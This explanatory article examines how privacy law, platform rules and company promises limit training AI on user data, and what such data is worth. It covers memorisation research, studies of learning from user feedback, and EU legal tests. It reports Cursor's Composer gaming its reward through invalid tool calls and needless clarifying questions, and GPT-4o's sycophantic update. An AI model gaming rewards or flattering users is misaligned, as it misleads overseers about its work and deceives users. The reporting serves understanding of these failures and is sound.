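# Privacy limits on user data for training AI, and how companies weigh the two

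## What is user data in AI, and what keeps companies from training on it?

User data is what people put into a product or do in it, such as the messages and photos they store, the requests they make, and their reactions to the results. Makers of AI products want this data for training, which uses examples to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). What the model learns this way lasts and serves every user. Privacy law, the rules of online platforms, and companies' own promises restrict this use to degrees that vary by country and company. Developers have responded partly by looking for other data and partly by building methods that learn something from user data without anyone reading it.

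A phone might use a language model to summarize each email in a line or two for the inbox. The company that makes the model would like to know how long people's emails are, what languages they are in, and what they are about. It would also like to know which summaries were wrong, and how often someone opened a message and found that the summary had left out the most important point. The simplest way to find out would be to collect a few million messages, along with their summaries and a record of what each reader did next.

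Apple summarizes users' emails without collecting them. To learn what people write about, it has a model write artificial emails, such as "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?", and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its topic, language and length. Apple sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few of its own recent emails and reports which artificial email is closest, with random noise added so that Apple cannot tell what any one device picked. Apple sees which artificial emails come up most often across all the devices, but never the real emails. It learns roughly what people write about, but not whether a particular summary was right.

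### Where training data comes from

User data is only one of the things a developer can train on. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sorts the possible sources. Regrouped slightly, they are:

- Public web pages, which developers gather with crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) or download as ready-made collections.
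- Licensed works. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, list prices of $5,000 per title for HarperCollins books and more than $250 million over five years for News Corp's deal with OpenAI.
- The output of paid annotators, who label examples, write good answers for a model to imitate, or judge which of two answers is better. Mercor, a firm that supplies experts for this kind of work, takes in about $450 million a year.
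- Users' content, meaning the emails, documents, photos and posts that people keep or publish for purposes of their own. Meta trains on posts and photos that users have set to public but not on their private messages, PolitiFact reports.
- Interaction data, the record of requests to an AI product and of how users responded: whether they accepted an answer, corrected it, asked again or gave up. Developers prize it because no other source shows how their own product fared with the people using it.

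The Commission groups users' content and interaction data under one heading but asks about them separately. One question covers users' exchanges with the provider's AI models, and another covers the provider's other services, such as mail.

Many developers add synthetic data, artificial examples that a model writes. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, synthetic data, and whatever "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". OpenAI's users can opt out. Apple's equivalent list (2026) is almost the same, except that it includes data from participants in user studies instead of data from users.

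Developers use these sources at different stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of material. Only the web is large enough to supply most of it, and developers add licensed works. Post-training then makes the model a usable product with much smaller, more targeted datasets: instructions paired with good answers, human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning tasks, in which the developer rewards the model for success. Annotators' work and interaction data mostly enter at this stage. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes much the same division. It also states that Google trains on users' chats with Gemini Apps, but does not specify the stage.

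The division is not strict. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition*, a senior Google engineer testified that search data went into pre-training the model behind AI Overviews, the written answers that appear in Google Search. User feedback trained a separate model that determines whether to show an overview. Phone software that selects which emails to summarize has a similar task, for which users' reactions would be more relevant than any amount of web text. User data also helps with testing. Apple wants to know which requests are popular partly so that it can test new models on them.

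### Training on an email, and reading it to answer

When a phone uses an AI model to summarise an email, the model computes the summary without changing its parameters, so it keeps no trace of the email once the phone discards the input. To train the model on that email, by contrast, the developer runs the text through it, measures how badly it predicted each token, and adjusts the parameters to make the text slightly more probable. Every copy of the trained model includes that adjustment, and deleting the email later does not undo it.

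Most company promises depend on the difference between processing data and training on it. Google Cloud tells customers that Gemini for Google Cloud does not train on their prompts or its responses, and that it uses the data they send only to answer the request. In November 2025, after reports that Google was feeding people's mail to its AI, the company said that it does not use Gmail content to train its Gemini model and that Gmail's "smart features" had existed for many years, according to BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models*. A smart feature can process a message without using it for training, so Google's denial could be true even if its software reads the mail.

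However, an email that is off limits for training while it sits in the inbox can become training material once its owner shares it with Google's chatbot. In its help page *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google warns holders of personal accounts that it may use their Workspace data (Gmail, Docs and the rest of Google's office programs) for training if they choose to share it with Gemini Apps.

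European disclosure rules make the same distinction. The European Commission wants providers to account for data from every stage of training, but not for data that a model only processes while it runs, unless the model "actively learns" from it.

A company that promises not to train on a user's requests may still keep them, let staff read them, or use them to choose advertisements. It may also store notes about the user and add them to later requests. Many products fit their output to each user this way (personalisation), without changing the model's parameters. *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta says it can use people's exchanges with its assistant to personalise content and ads across its services. The article concludes that whether a company trains on prompts is no longer the key distinction. That seems right for advertising and persuasion,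 but training still matters most for the risk that one person's words appear in a stranger's answer, because a model cannot memorise text it was not trained on.

### Law, platform rules and promises

Three kinds of limit keep user data out of training. In the EU and the UK, the law requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* records that LinkedIn was already training its generative AI on members' profiles and public posts in the United States when it extended the practice to the EU, the UK and a few other places. In those places, it uses the data unless the member objects. This sequence is consistent with the law having determined the timing, but a change of terms does not show a company's motive.

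Platform rules restrict how other companies use user data. Axios' *What Google's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that YouTube uses the videos people upload to develop its own AI products but objects when other companies train on them.

A company's own promise can be stricter than the law. Apple says it does not use its users' private personal data or their interactions to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its features. The law does not require this everywhere. Google, for example, trains on chats and asks for consent where the law requires it.

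These limits leave companies short of permission to use data, though the data itself is plentiful. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite an estimate that foundation models use less than 0.01% of the world's data, with most of the rest in private databases or behind logins. The figure is rough, and much of the rest would presumably be useless for training a language model. But the emails that would best improve email summaries do exist, on the phones of the people who use the feature.

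Reddit's dealings with AI developers show that what keeps companies from training on user data has little to do with the text itself. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over the alleged scraping of users' comments, a case that AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* mentions. The people who wrote the comments have little part in either the deal or the lawsuit. Of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only 7 pay the original creators.

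### How a model can give away its training text

If training dissolved every message into a general knowledge of language, there would be less reason to keep private mail out of it. Mostly it does, but some texts survive whole. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, treat a sequence as memorised when the model gives that specific piece of training text an unusually high probability. Extraction is narrower: someone prompts the model and gets the memorised text back. For a prompt p and a continuation y of n tokens, the probability in question is

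q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the model's probability for the next token given everything before it. Because the factors multiply, a long or arbitrary string has a tiny probability unless the model is close to certain at every step. A model guessing ten random digits would hit a given number once in ten billion tries. If it produces that number once in a hundred, it has stored it.

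This kind of storage results from how models are trained. Training raises the probability a model assigns to every text in the training set. Grammar and general facts help little in predicting a phone number, so the model has to store the digits. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, a survey by Saha and Sinha (2025), reports that the rate at which a model regenerates a sequence rises more than proportionally with the number of copies in its training data. But *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce a long random identifier that appeared in only one of its training documents.

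One of the first demonstrations, *The Secret Sharer* (2018), used emails from Enron employees. An American energy regulator had published several hundred thousand of these messages while investigating the company. The researchers picked employees who had typed at least one secret into their email and trained a small language model on each one's messages. They then searched each model for the strings to which it assigned the highest probability, and within a few hours found credit card and social security numbers.

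Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested whether models reveal email addresses from the Enron mail, which is part of a public training set behind several open models. They prompted one of these, GPT-J-6B, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct addresses from the Enron messages, which made up 7.5% of everything in the replies that looked like an email address. The rest matched no address in the Enron messages and could be real or invented. The model may have produced some of the 374 by following the pattern first.last@enron.com, but this still exposes the person. Within one family of models, identical except in scale, a model about nine times larger produced about 40 times as many real addresses. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, found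 the same trend when they prompted models with the exact text that preceded each item in training. The largest model they tested completed 13.6% of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses word for word, and the smallest completed 2.7%.

These models are all small and old by present standards, and they lack the safeguards of a commercial product. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim. Most of the other experiments yielded 10% of a book or less. A famous novel is close to the worst case because the web is full of copies and quotations of it, whereas a private email is not widely copied. The result therefore proves that commercial safeguards can fail, but it does not show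 how often a current product would leak a user's message.

Such counts can overstate or understate memorisation. Cooper and colleagues tested how well OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, could complete passages from Wikipedia. It got the next ten tokens exactly right for about 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With books and a different model, they found memorisation that sampling would miss. The model's probability of producing some passages was far too high to be chance, but too low for them to appear in any feasible number of samples.

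Prompting a model can show that it has memorised a text but can't rule out memorisation, because a text that doesn't appear under one set of prompts may appear under another. A company that wants assurance that a model hasn't memorised its users' mail has to act before or during training, by leaving the messages out or by mathematically limiting how much any one person's data can change the trained model.

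## How much does training on user data improve a product?

A company that keeps its users' messages out of training gives up whatever the model would have learned from them. Few measurements of that loss are public. The most direct come from Cursor, which trains on its users' reactions and has published some of the results. Academic researchers have run smaller experiments on chat logs that people agreed to share. Most of the measured gains are modest, and they depend heavily on how well the developer interprets what users do.

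### Training on users' reactions at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models and trains two of them on what programmers do in it. The simpler one, Tab, predicts the programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company uses this record for reinforcement learning. Suppose a suggestion is worth showing only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor could then assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

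0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training makes the model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward and less likely to repeat those that incurred a penalty, so over time it learns to show nothing when the programmer would probably say no. The reward Cursor really uses also takes account of the length of a suggestion and of what the model might suggest next.

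The Tab model trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. Programmers therefore probably accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while fewer unwanted ones interrupt them.

Cursor's larger model, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. Here the training loop, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, has five steps:

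1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users, and the editor records how they respond to its work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these exchanges and converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training software calculates from the rewards how to adjust all the model's parameters, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
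5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the loop starts again.

One round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The speed matters because the method works best when users are reacting to the same model that Cursor is training, and each update slightly changes how the model behaves. Individual reactions are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them. A company with few users would find it hard to keep up this pace.

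Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, where software can check whether the code works. Cursor does this too, but a simulation leaves out the person giving the instructions, who is much harder to imitate than the computer. Training on real use avoids the need to imitate that person.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues do not report how many people took part, how uncertain the results are, or how many rounds of the loop produced them. The first two measures also resemble the user reactions that Cursor turns into rewards. They are good evidence that the loop changes users' behaviour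 as intended, but weaker evidence that the code is better by an independent standard.

Programming is also unusually well suited to training on user data. A programmer who dislikes an edit undoes it or complains, and most of this feedback reaches Cursor within an hour, whereas someone who reads a poor summary of an email may do nothing.

### What chat logs add

Chatbot users seldom say how good an answer was, but they often reveal it by asking again. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify user messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in exchange for sharing their logs. About 27% of the messages were second attempts that contained feedback, such as a correction or a clarification, while only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% were second attempts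 with feedback.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in two ways. In the first, the model used each complaint to rewrite the answer that had drawn it, and training made the rewrite more probable and the original less so. In the second, the model wrote 64 answers to each request, a separate scoring model ranked them using a summary of that user's earlier conversations, and training favoured the best answer over the worst. Each method had a control that used the same requests but left out the complaint or the user's history.

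The table gives two results for each version. The first is how often OpenAI's o3 model, acting as judge, preferred that version's answer over ChatGPT's original answer in conversations held out of training. The second is the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions that don't come from any particular user.

| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
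| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the user's complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites with the user's complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Ranking without the user's history | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Ranking with the user's history | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement also occurred in the controls. Rewriting without the complaint raised the win rate by 13.8 points, and including the complaint added another 5.7. The controls still used people's real requests, which are also user data, so the 5.7 points measure only the value of the reactions. On AlpacaEval, the reactions and histories added less than a point. Ten human participants preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained model's in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons, but those figures include gains that don't depend on feedback.

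Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needed neither rewrites nor a scoring model. They used the fact that a model often recognises its mistake once it sees the user's next message. Take a conversation x, the model's answer y, and the user's reply o. For each token yᵢ of the answer, the training signal is

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ]

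where π is the probability the model assigns to the token, with the user's reply in view in the numerator and without it in the denominator. If someone asks for a YES or NO and gets "YES, water is wet", the complaint "I said YES or NO only" makes the extra words less probable in hindsight. Their Aᵢ is negative, and training suppresses them. If the user instead changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

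Training on 14,000 conversations raised each of five benchmark scores for Qwen3-8B, another small open model, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The conversations came from about 3% of WildChat that others had selected for signs of feedback. With 14,000 conversations picked at random, the largest gain was 1.4 points, and the score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell by 0.6. Training a smaller Qwen model simply to reproduce the logged answers worked much worse than learning from users' replies, and halved its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of those answers came from older models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

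### Why the studies disagree

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reached a less encouraging result in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They took conversations in which a user had complained and used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to write better answers. It wrote one answer from the original request alone and another from the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models on each set of answers.

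Including users' complaints when training Mistral-7B on WildChat conversations raised its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 5.77 to 6.32. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, including them lowered the score from 51.7 to 31.8. The versions trained with and without the complaints both still did far better than the original model, because both had learned from GPT-4o-mini.

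These studies may conflict partly because they all rely on AI models to compare answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such judges often miss the improvements that feedback produces. They collected 1,000 complaints from real chats and asked two models to revise the faulty answers with and without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 53% with it and 26% without it.

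The researchers then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and showed both revisions to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and in 54% when Qwen had. In further tests with planted errors, a model judged answers less accurately on questions where it could not fix the error without help. Judges also tended to favor changes in style over corrections to content.

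This would explain why the feedback in Liu and colleagues' study looked weaker than it was, but it isn't conclusive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the effect of feedback on revision, not on training. They also used an AI model to judge whether a revision had fixed the problem, and on the real chats its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better on the planted errors, at 0.81, and feedback raised the share of successful repairs there too, by 9 points for the larger model and over 30 for the smaller.

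A second explanation is that many complaints should not change how a model treats everyone. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan has expressed a preference rather than pointed out a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues judged that only 48% of the real complaints they examined should apply to other people asking the same question. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow WildBench's detailed, explicit requests less closely.

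Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a training method around this distinction in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. It splits each message into parts and sorts them by how they should affect training. A factual correction changes the model's default behaviour, because every good answer to that request would need it. A request for a kitchen analogy trains a separate component that decides when to apply such refinements, and an unrelated request for a poem changes nothing.

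Filtering makes a large difference for the same reason. When Jin and colleagues left out the step that discards poor rewrites, the improvement in their test on users' conversations shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Without that step, they would have reported that feedback has doubtful value, as Liu and colleagues did.

Differences between the tests may partly explain why the results differ. Users' reactions help most when the test involves those users and their tasks, and add little on general benchmarks. None of these studies trained a frontier model, and most of the logs come from ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Better models make fewer of the mistakes those users complained about. Gemini 3 Flash gained less from feedback than the small Qwen model did, though its rise from 70% to 89% is still substantial.

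### Taking personal data away at Alibaba

The largest measured effect of withholding user data comes from shopping. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, on a random subset of 555,800 customers. It took place on a day in the summer of 2019 with no major promotions. Three of the paper's five authors were Alibaba employees.

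For half of these customers, the homepage recommended products as usual. For the other half, Alibaba withheld all personal data from the recommendation algorithm, including demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases. The algorithm could still use information about products and sellers, so it recommended whatever was popular. The number of different products on people's homepages dropped from 4 million to about 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches, and the top 1,000 took up about 90% of the slots.

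Customers shown these generic recommendations clicked on 1.1% of them, compared with 4.5% in the other group. They also viewed 33.6% fewer products on the homepage and spent 81.1% less through it. Sales fell by 90% for small sellers and 79% for the leading sellers. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) reports that the effect among customers was greatest for women, newcomers to the site, and people in smaller cities and towns.

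The 81% figure covers only purchases through homepage recommendations. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the same experiment, found that people who saw worse recommendations used the search bar more, and that extra purchases there made up for 52.8% of the lost spending. It also found that purchases through search rose by 6.4%. If the 6.4% refers to spending, customers were already spending several times as much through search as through the homepage, and the loss across both channels together was only about 5%.

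Even the smaller figure probably overstates the effect of a realistic privacy rule. Yuan and colleagues compare the experiment to "the most stringent policy". If a rule required consent, Alibaba could still use the data of everyone who agreed, and if a rule banned buying data from other companies, it could still use its own sales records. Alibaba would also have time to adapt, for example by asking shoppers what they were looking for or designing a recommender that needs less information about them. In the experiment, it removed the personal data from an algorithm built to use it. But one day is too short to reveal slower damage, such as customers who stop visiting or small sellers who leave the platform.

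The experiment also measured the effect of personalisation rather than training. Both groups got recommendations from the same algorithm, but it could use each customer's data to choose products for only one group. The 81% is therefore weak evidence of what a company loses if it gives up training on user data but can still use each person's data to serve that person.

### Diminishing returns

Most companies face a choice between more data and less, where Alibaba's experiment compared everything with nothing. A common way to describe how a model improves with the number of examples, n, is a power law:

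error ∝ n^(−β)

The exponent β determines how quickly the error falls as data increases. With β = 0.1, a company with eight times the data has 8^(−0.1) ≈ 0.81 times the error, a reduction of about 19%. Reducing the error by another 19% requires eight times as much data again, or 64 times the original amount. The table shows how the reduction varies with the exponent. Its values are assumptions chosen to illustrate the range, not measurements of any product.

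| β | Error reduction from twice the data | Error reduction from eight times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 10% | about 1,000,000 times as much |
| 0.1 | 7% | 19% | about 1,000 times as much |
| 0.3 | 19% | 46% | about 10 times as much |

By the same formula, if only one user in eight lets a company train on their data and β is 0.1, the company's error will be about 23% higher than if everyone had agreed. How many agree depends largely on the company's default settings. The formula gives no useful estimate for a company with no user data (n = 0), but the earliest examples reduce error the most. With β = 0.1, one more example reduces error about 13 times as much for a company with a million examples as for one with ten million.

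The exponent can vary greatly with the task. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers suitable for beginners. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. Counting the lost comparisons as errors, the error rate fell from about 15% to about 5% with four times the data, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8. This is a rough estimate from two points, but a steep curve makes sense here because one person's taste in style is easy to learn, especially when a simulation expresses it consistently. Finding the rare failures of a product with millions of users would take far more data.

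The formula also treats all examples as equally informative. Jin and colleagues compared training on conversations from 1,268 people with training on a similar amount of data from just 10, and the larger group produced a better model. This suggests that a few messages from each of many users improve a model more than long histories from a few enthusiasts. It also suggests that the people who agree to share their data need to resemble those who don't. If only programmers opt in, more of their data will do little to improve the product for everyone else.

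A small improvement can still be worth a lot commercially, particularly if it draws users from a rival and their data then improves the product further. But the power law implies that a company already learning from a large and varied group of users loses little when some of them refuse to share their data.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

More user data does not help if the rewards derived from it are wrong. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever earns rewards, including behavior the developer never intended. Cursor found two such "reward hacks" in Composer.

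The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any exchange that contained an invalid call, so a task that ended this way could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second was harder to spot because it involved asking the user clarifying questions, which is sensible when an instruction is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question instead of attempting a risky edit. The reward never made it better to stop asking and write the code, and the share of responses with edits began to drop sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

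Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to detect, because people trying to get work done will object to cheating that would earn a model a higher score in a simulation. That is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't, but it depends on users disliking the behaviour.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Users liked the new version because it was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

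OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that this reward, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not isolate how much of the problem came from the buttons.

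OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test could not easily have revealed the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. Cursor's test of Composer has a similar weakness, though it is harder to get a programmer to keep an edit through flattery than to get a thumbs-up.

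Training on user approval can also reinforce behavior that a developer wants to prevent. Liu and colleagues examined messages in which users praised a model and found many cases where it had complied with a request it should have refused. Some users were praising the model to encourage it to go further.

Even sincere approval is misleading if the user can't see what went wrong. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied models small enough to run on a phone, which worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. In a customer service test, one judge was a second model that read the reactions of simulated customers. The customers saw the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent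 had failed and the customer had thanked it.

In a separate shopping test, models tended to deteriorate more over two weeks when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures. The relationship was strong, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between that share and final performance across 97 runs.

Email summaries pose the same difficulty. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell that it left out the most important sentence, and may even be grateful for the time saved. To learn from that reaction, the developer would need a way to compare the summary with the original message, which is the data people most want to keep private.

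## What do privacy laws allow companies to train on?

Privacy laws in the EU, the UK and the United States do not ban training on user data. EU law makes a company justify the training before it starts, and gives people rights over their data afterwards. The UK kept most of these rules when it left the EU. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the limits there depend mostly on what a company has promised and which state its users live in.

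### The EU's rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers training whenever the data includes personal data. Five of its rules matter most here:

- Legal ground. A company needs one of six grounds for using personal data. For training, the realistic ones are consent and legitimate interests, which lets a company go ahead without asking unless people's rights outweigh its interest.
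- Purpose limitation. A company must state why it collects data, and may reuse the data only for a compatible purpose. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is and what the new use could do to them.
- Data minimisation. A company may use only the personal data it needs for the purpose. This does not cap the size of a training set, but the developer has to explain why it needs the names and phone numbers in it.
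- Special categories. The GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters, with a short list of exceptions.
- Rights to object and to erasure. When a company relies on legitimate interests, people can object, and it must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. They can also have data deleted in certain cases, for instance after a successful objection.

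A developer that scrapes the web has no practical way to ask millions of strangers for consent. In *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded that legitimate interests is realistically the only legal ground such a developer can use. A company that trains on its own users' data could ask them for consent, so if it relies on legitimate interests instead, it has chosen to let users opt out rather than ask them to opt in.

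The ban on processing special categories of data, such as health information, is the hardest rule to satisfy because legitimate interests is not one of its exceptions. The main exceptions are explicit consent and data that people have manifestly made public about themselves. A public post about one's own cancer treatment may qualify, but a post about a friend's does not. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that one sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban if the company collected the data in bulk and could not separate the items. A literal reading of that decision would rule out almost any large training set.

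Jameson's *Mind the gap* says that no exception fits model development neatly, and describes a partial solution that EU regulators drafted in 2026 for web scraping. They would tolerate stray sensitive data, case by case, if four conditions hold: the processing resembles a search engine's, the developer did not mean to collect such data, it could not easily have known beforehand that it would collect them, and it takes steps to stop them from spreading. Chatbot logs would probably fail the third condition, because the company knows that people ask chatbots about their health.

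Private messages have further protection under the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on the confidentiality of communications. With narrow exceptions, the directive bars mail and messaging providers from using the content of messages without the consent of the users concerned. A provider that wanted to train an email summariser on real inboxes in the EU therefore probably could not rely on legitimate interests, and might need consent from the people who wrote to its users as well as from the users themselves.

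### The legitimate interests test

Ireland's data protection authority supervises many large American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In 2024 it asked for an EU-wide answer on whether companies could lawfully train on personal data, Euronews (2024) reported. The request went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) accepted legitimate interests as a possible legal ground for training if the company passes all three steps of a test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form in November 2026, set out the same test for every use of personal data. The company has to carry out and document the assessment before it starts using the data.

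1. The company identifies a legitimate interest. It must be lawful, clearly stated, and present rather than speculative. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* lists two of the Opinion's examples, a conversational agent that helps users and the use of AI to improve cybersecurity. Most AI products can pass this step.
2. It shows that the processing is necessary. If it could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means, it fails. The Opinion has regulators consider whether a model could do without personal data, or with less of it.
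3. It weighs its interest against those of the people concerned. This depends on how sensitive the data is, what harm could follow, and whether people could reasonably expect the use. Public posts count differently from private ones, and a line in a privacy policy does not by itself create an expectation.

The phrase "just as effectively" in the second step makes technical results legally relevant. If a company could train its email summariser on artificial emails and get summaries as good as those from real ones, it would have no case for using real emails. If the artificial emails gave noticeably worse summaries, the company could argue that it needed real ones, but it would still have to pass the balancing test in step three.

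A company can strengthen its case in that balancing with safeguards beyond what the law already requires. The Opinion's examples include masking names, leaving a reasonable interval between collecting data and training on it, and letting people opt out in advance without giving a reason. It assigns no weights to these safeguards, so two regulators could disagree on the same facts. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* stresses that companies cannot treat legitimate interests as the default.

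The Opinion also says that a finished model can itself contain personal data. A developer may call a model anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the chances of identifying the people whose data went into it and of extracting their data through queries are both insignificant. GPT-J-6B would have difficulty meeting that standard, because Makhlouf and colleagues obtained 374 real Enron addresses from it by prompting it with blank email headers.

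### Meta and the posts of EU adults

In June 2024 Meta told European users that it would soon train its AI on their public posts and photos, citing "legitimate interests" as its legal basis. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and within days Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's data protection authority.

Meta tried again in April 2025, four months after the Opinion, with a start date of 27 May. The new plan covered adults' public posts and comments and their exchanges with Meta's AI assistant, but left out private messages and the accounts of under-18s. Meta notified users in its apps and by email and gave them a simpler objection form that did not require a reason. The Irish authority let the plan go ahead and asked Meta to report on how its safeguards were working.

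A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, went to court to stop it. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction, following the three steps closely:

- Building AI suited to European users was a legitimate interest.
- Training needed large amounts of data that Meta could not practicably anonymise in full, and the court saw no milder means that would work equally well.
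- Meta's interest prevailed in the balancing because the posts were already public and search engines could find them, Meta would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could keep their posts out by objecting or by making them private.

The court accepted that the training set would contain some sensitive data, including data about people who had never used Meta's services, but did not consider this a reason to stop the training as a whole. It also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data across services, because Meta was not linking records about the same person.

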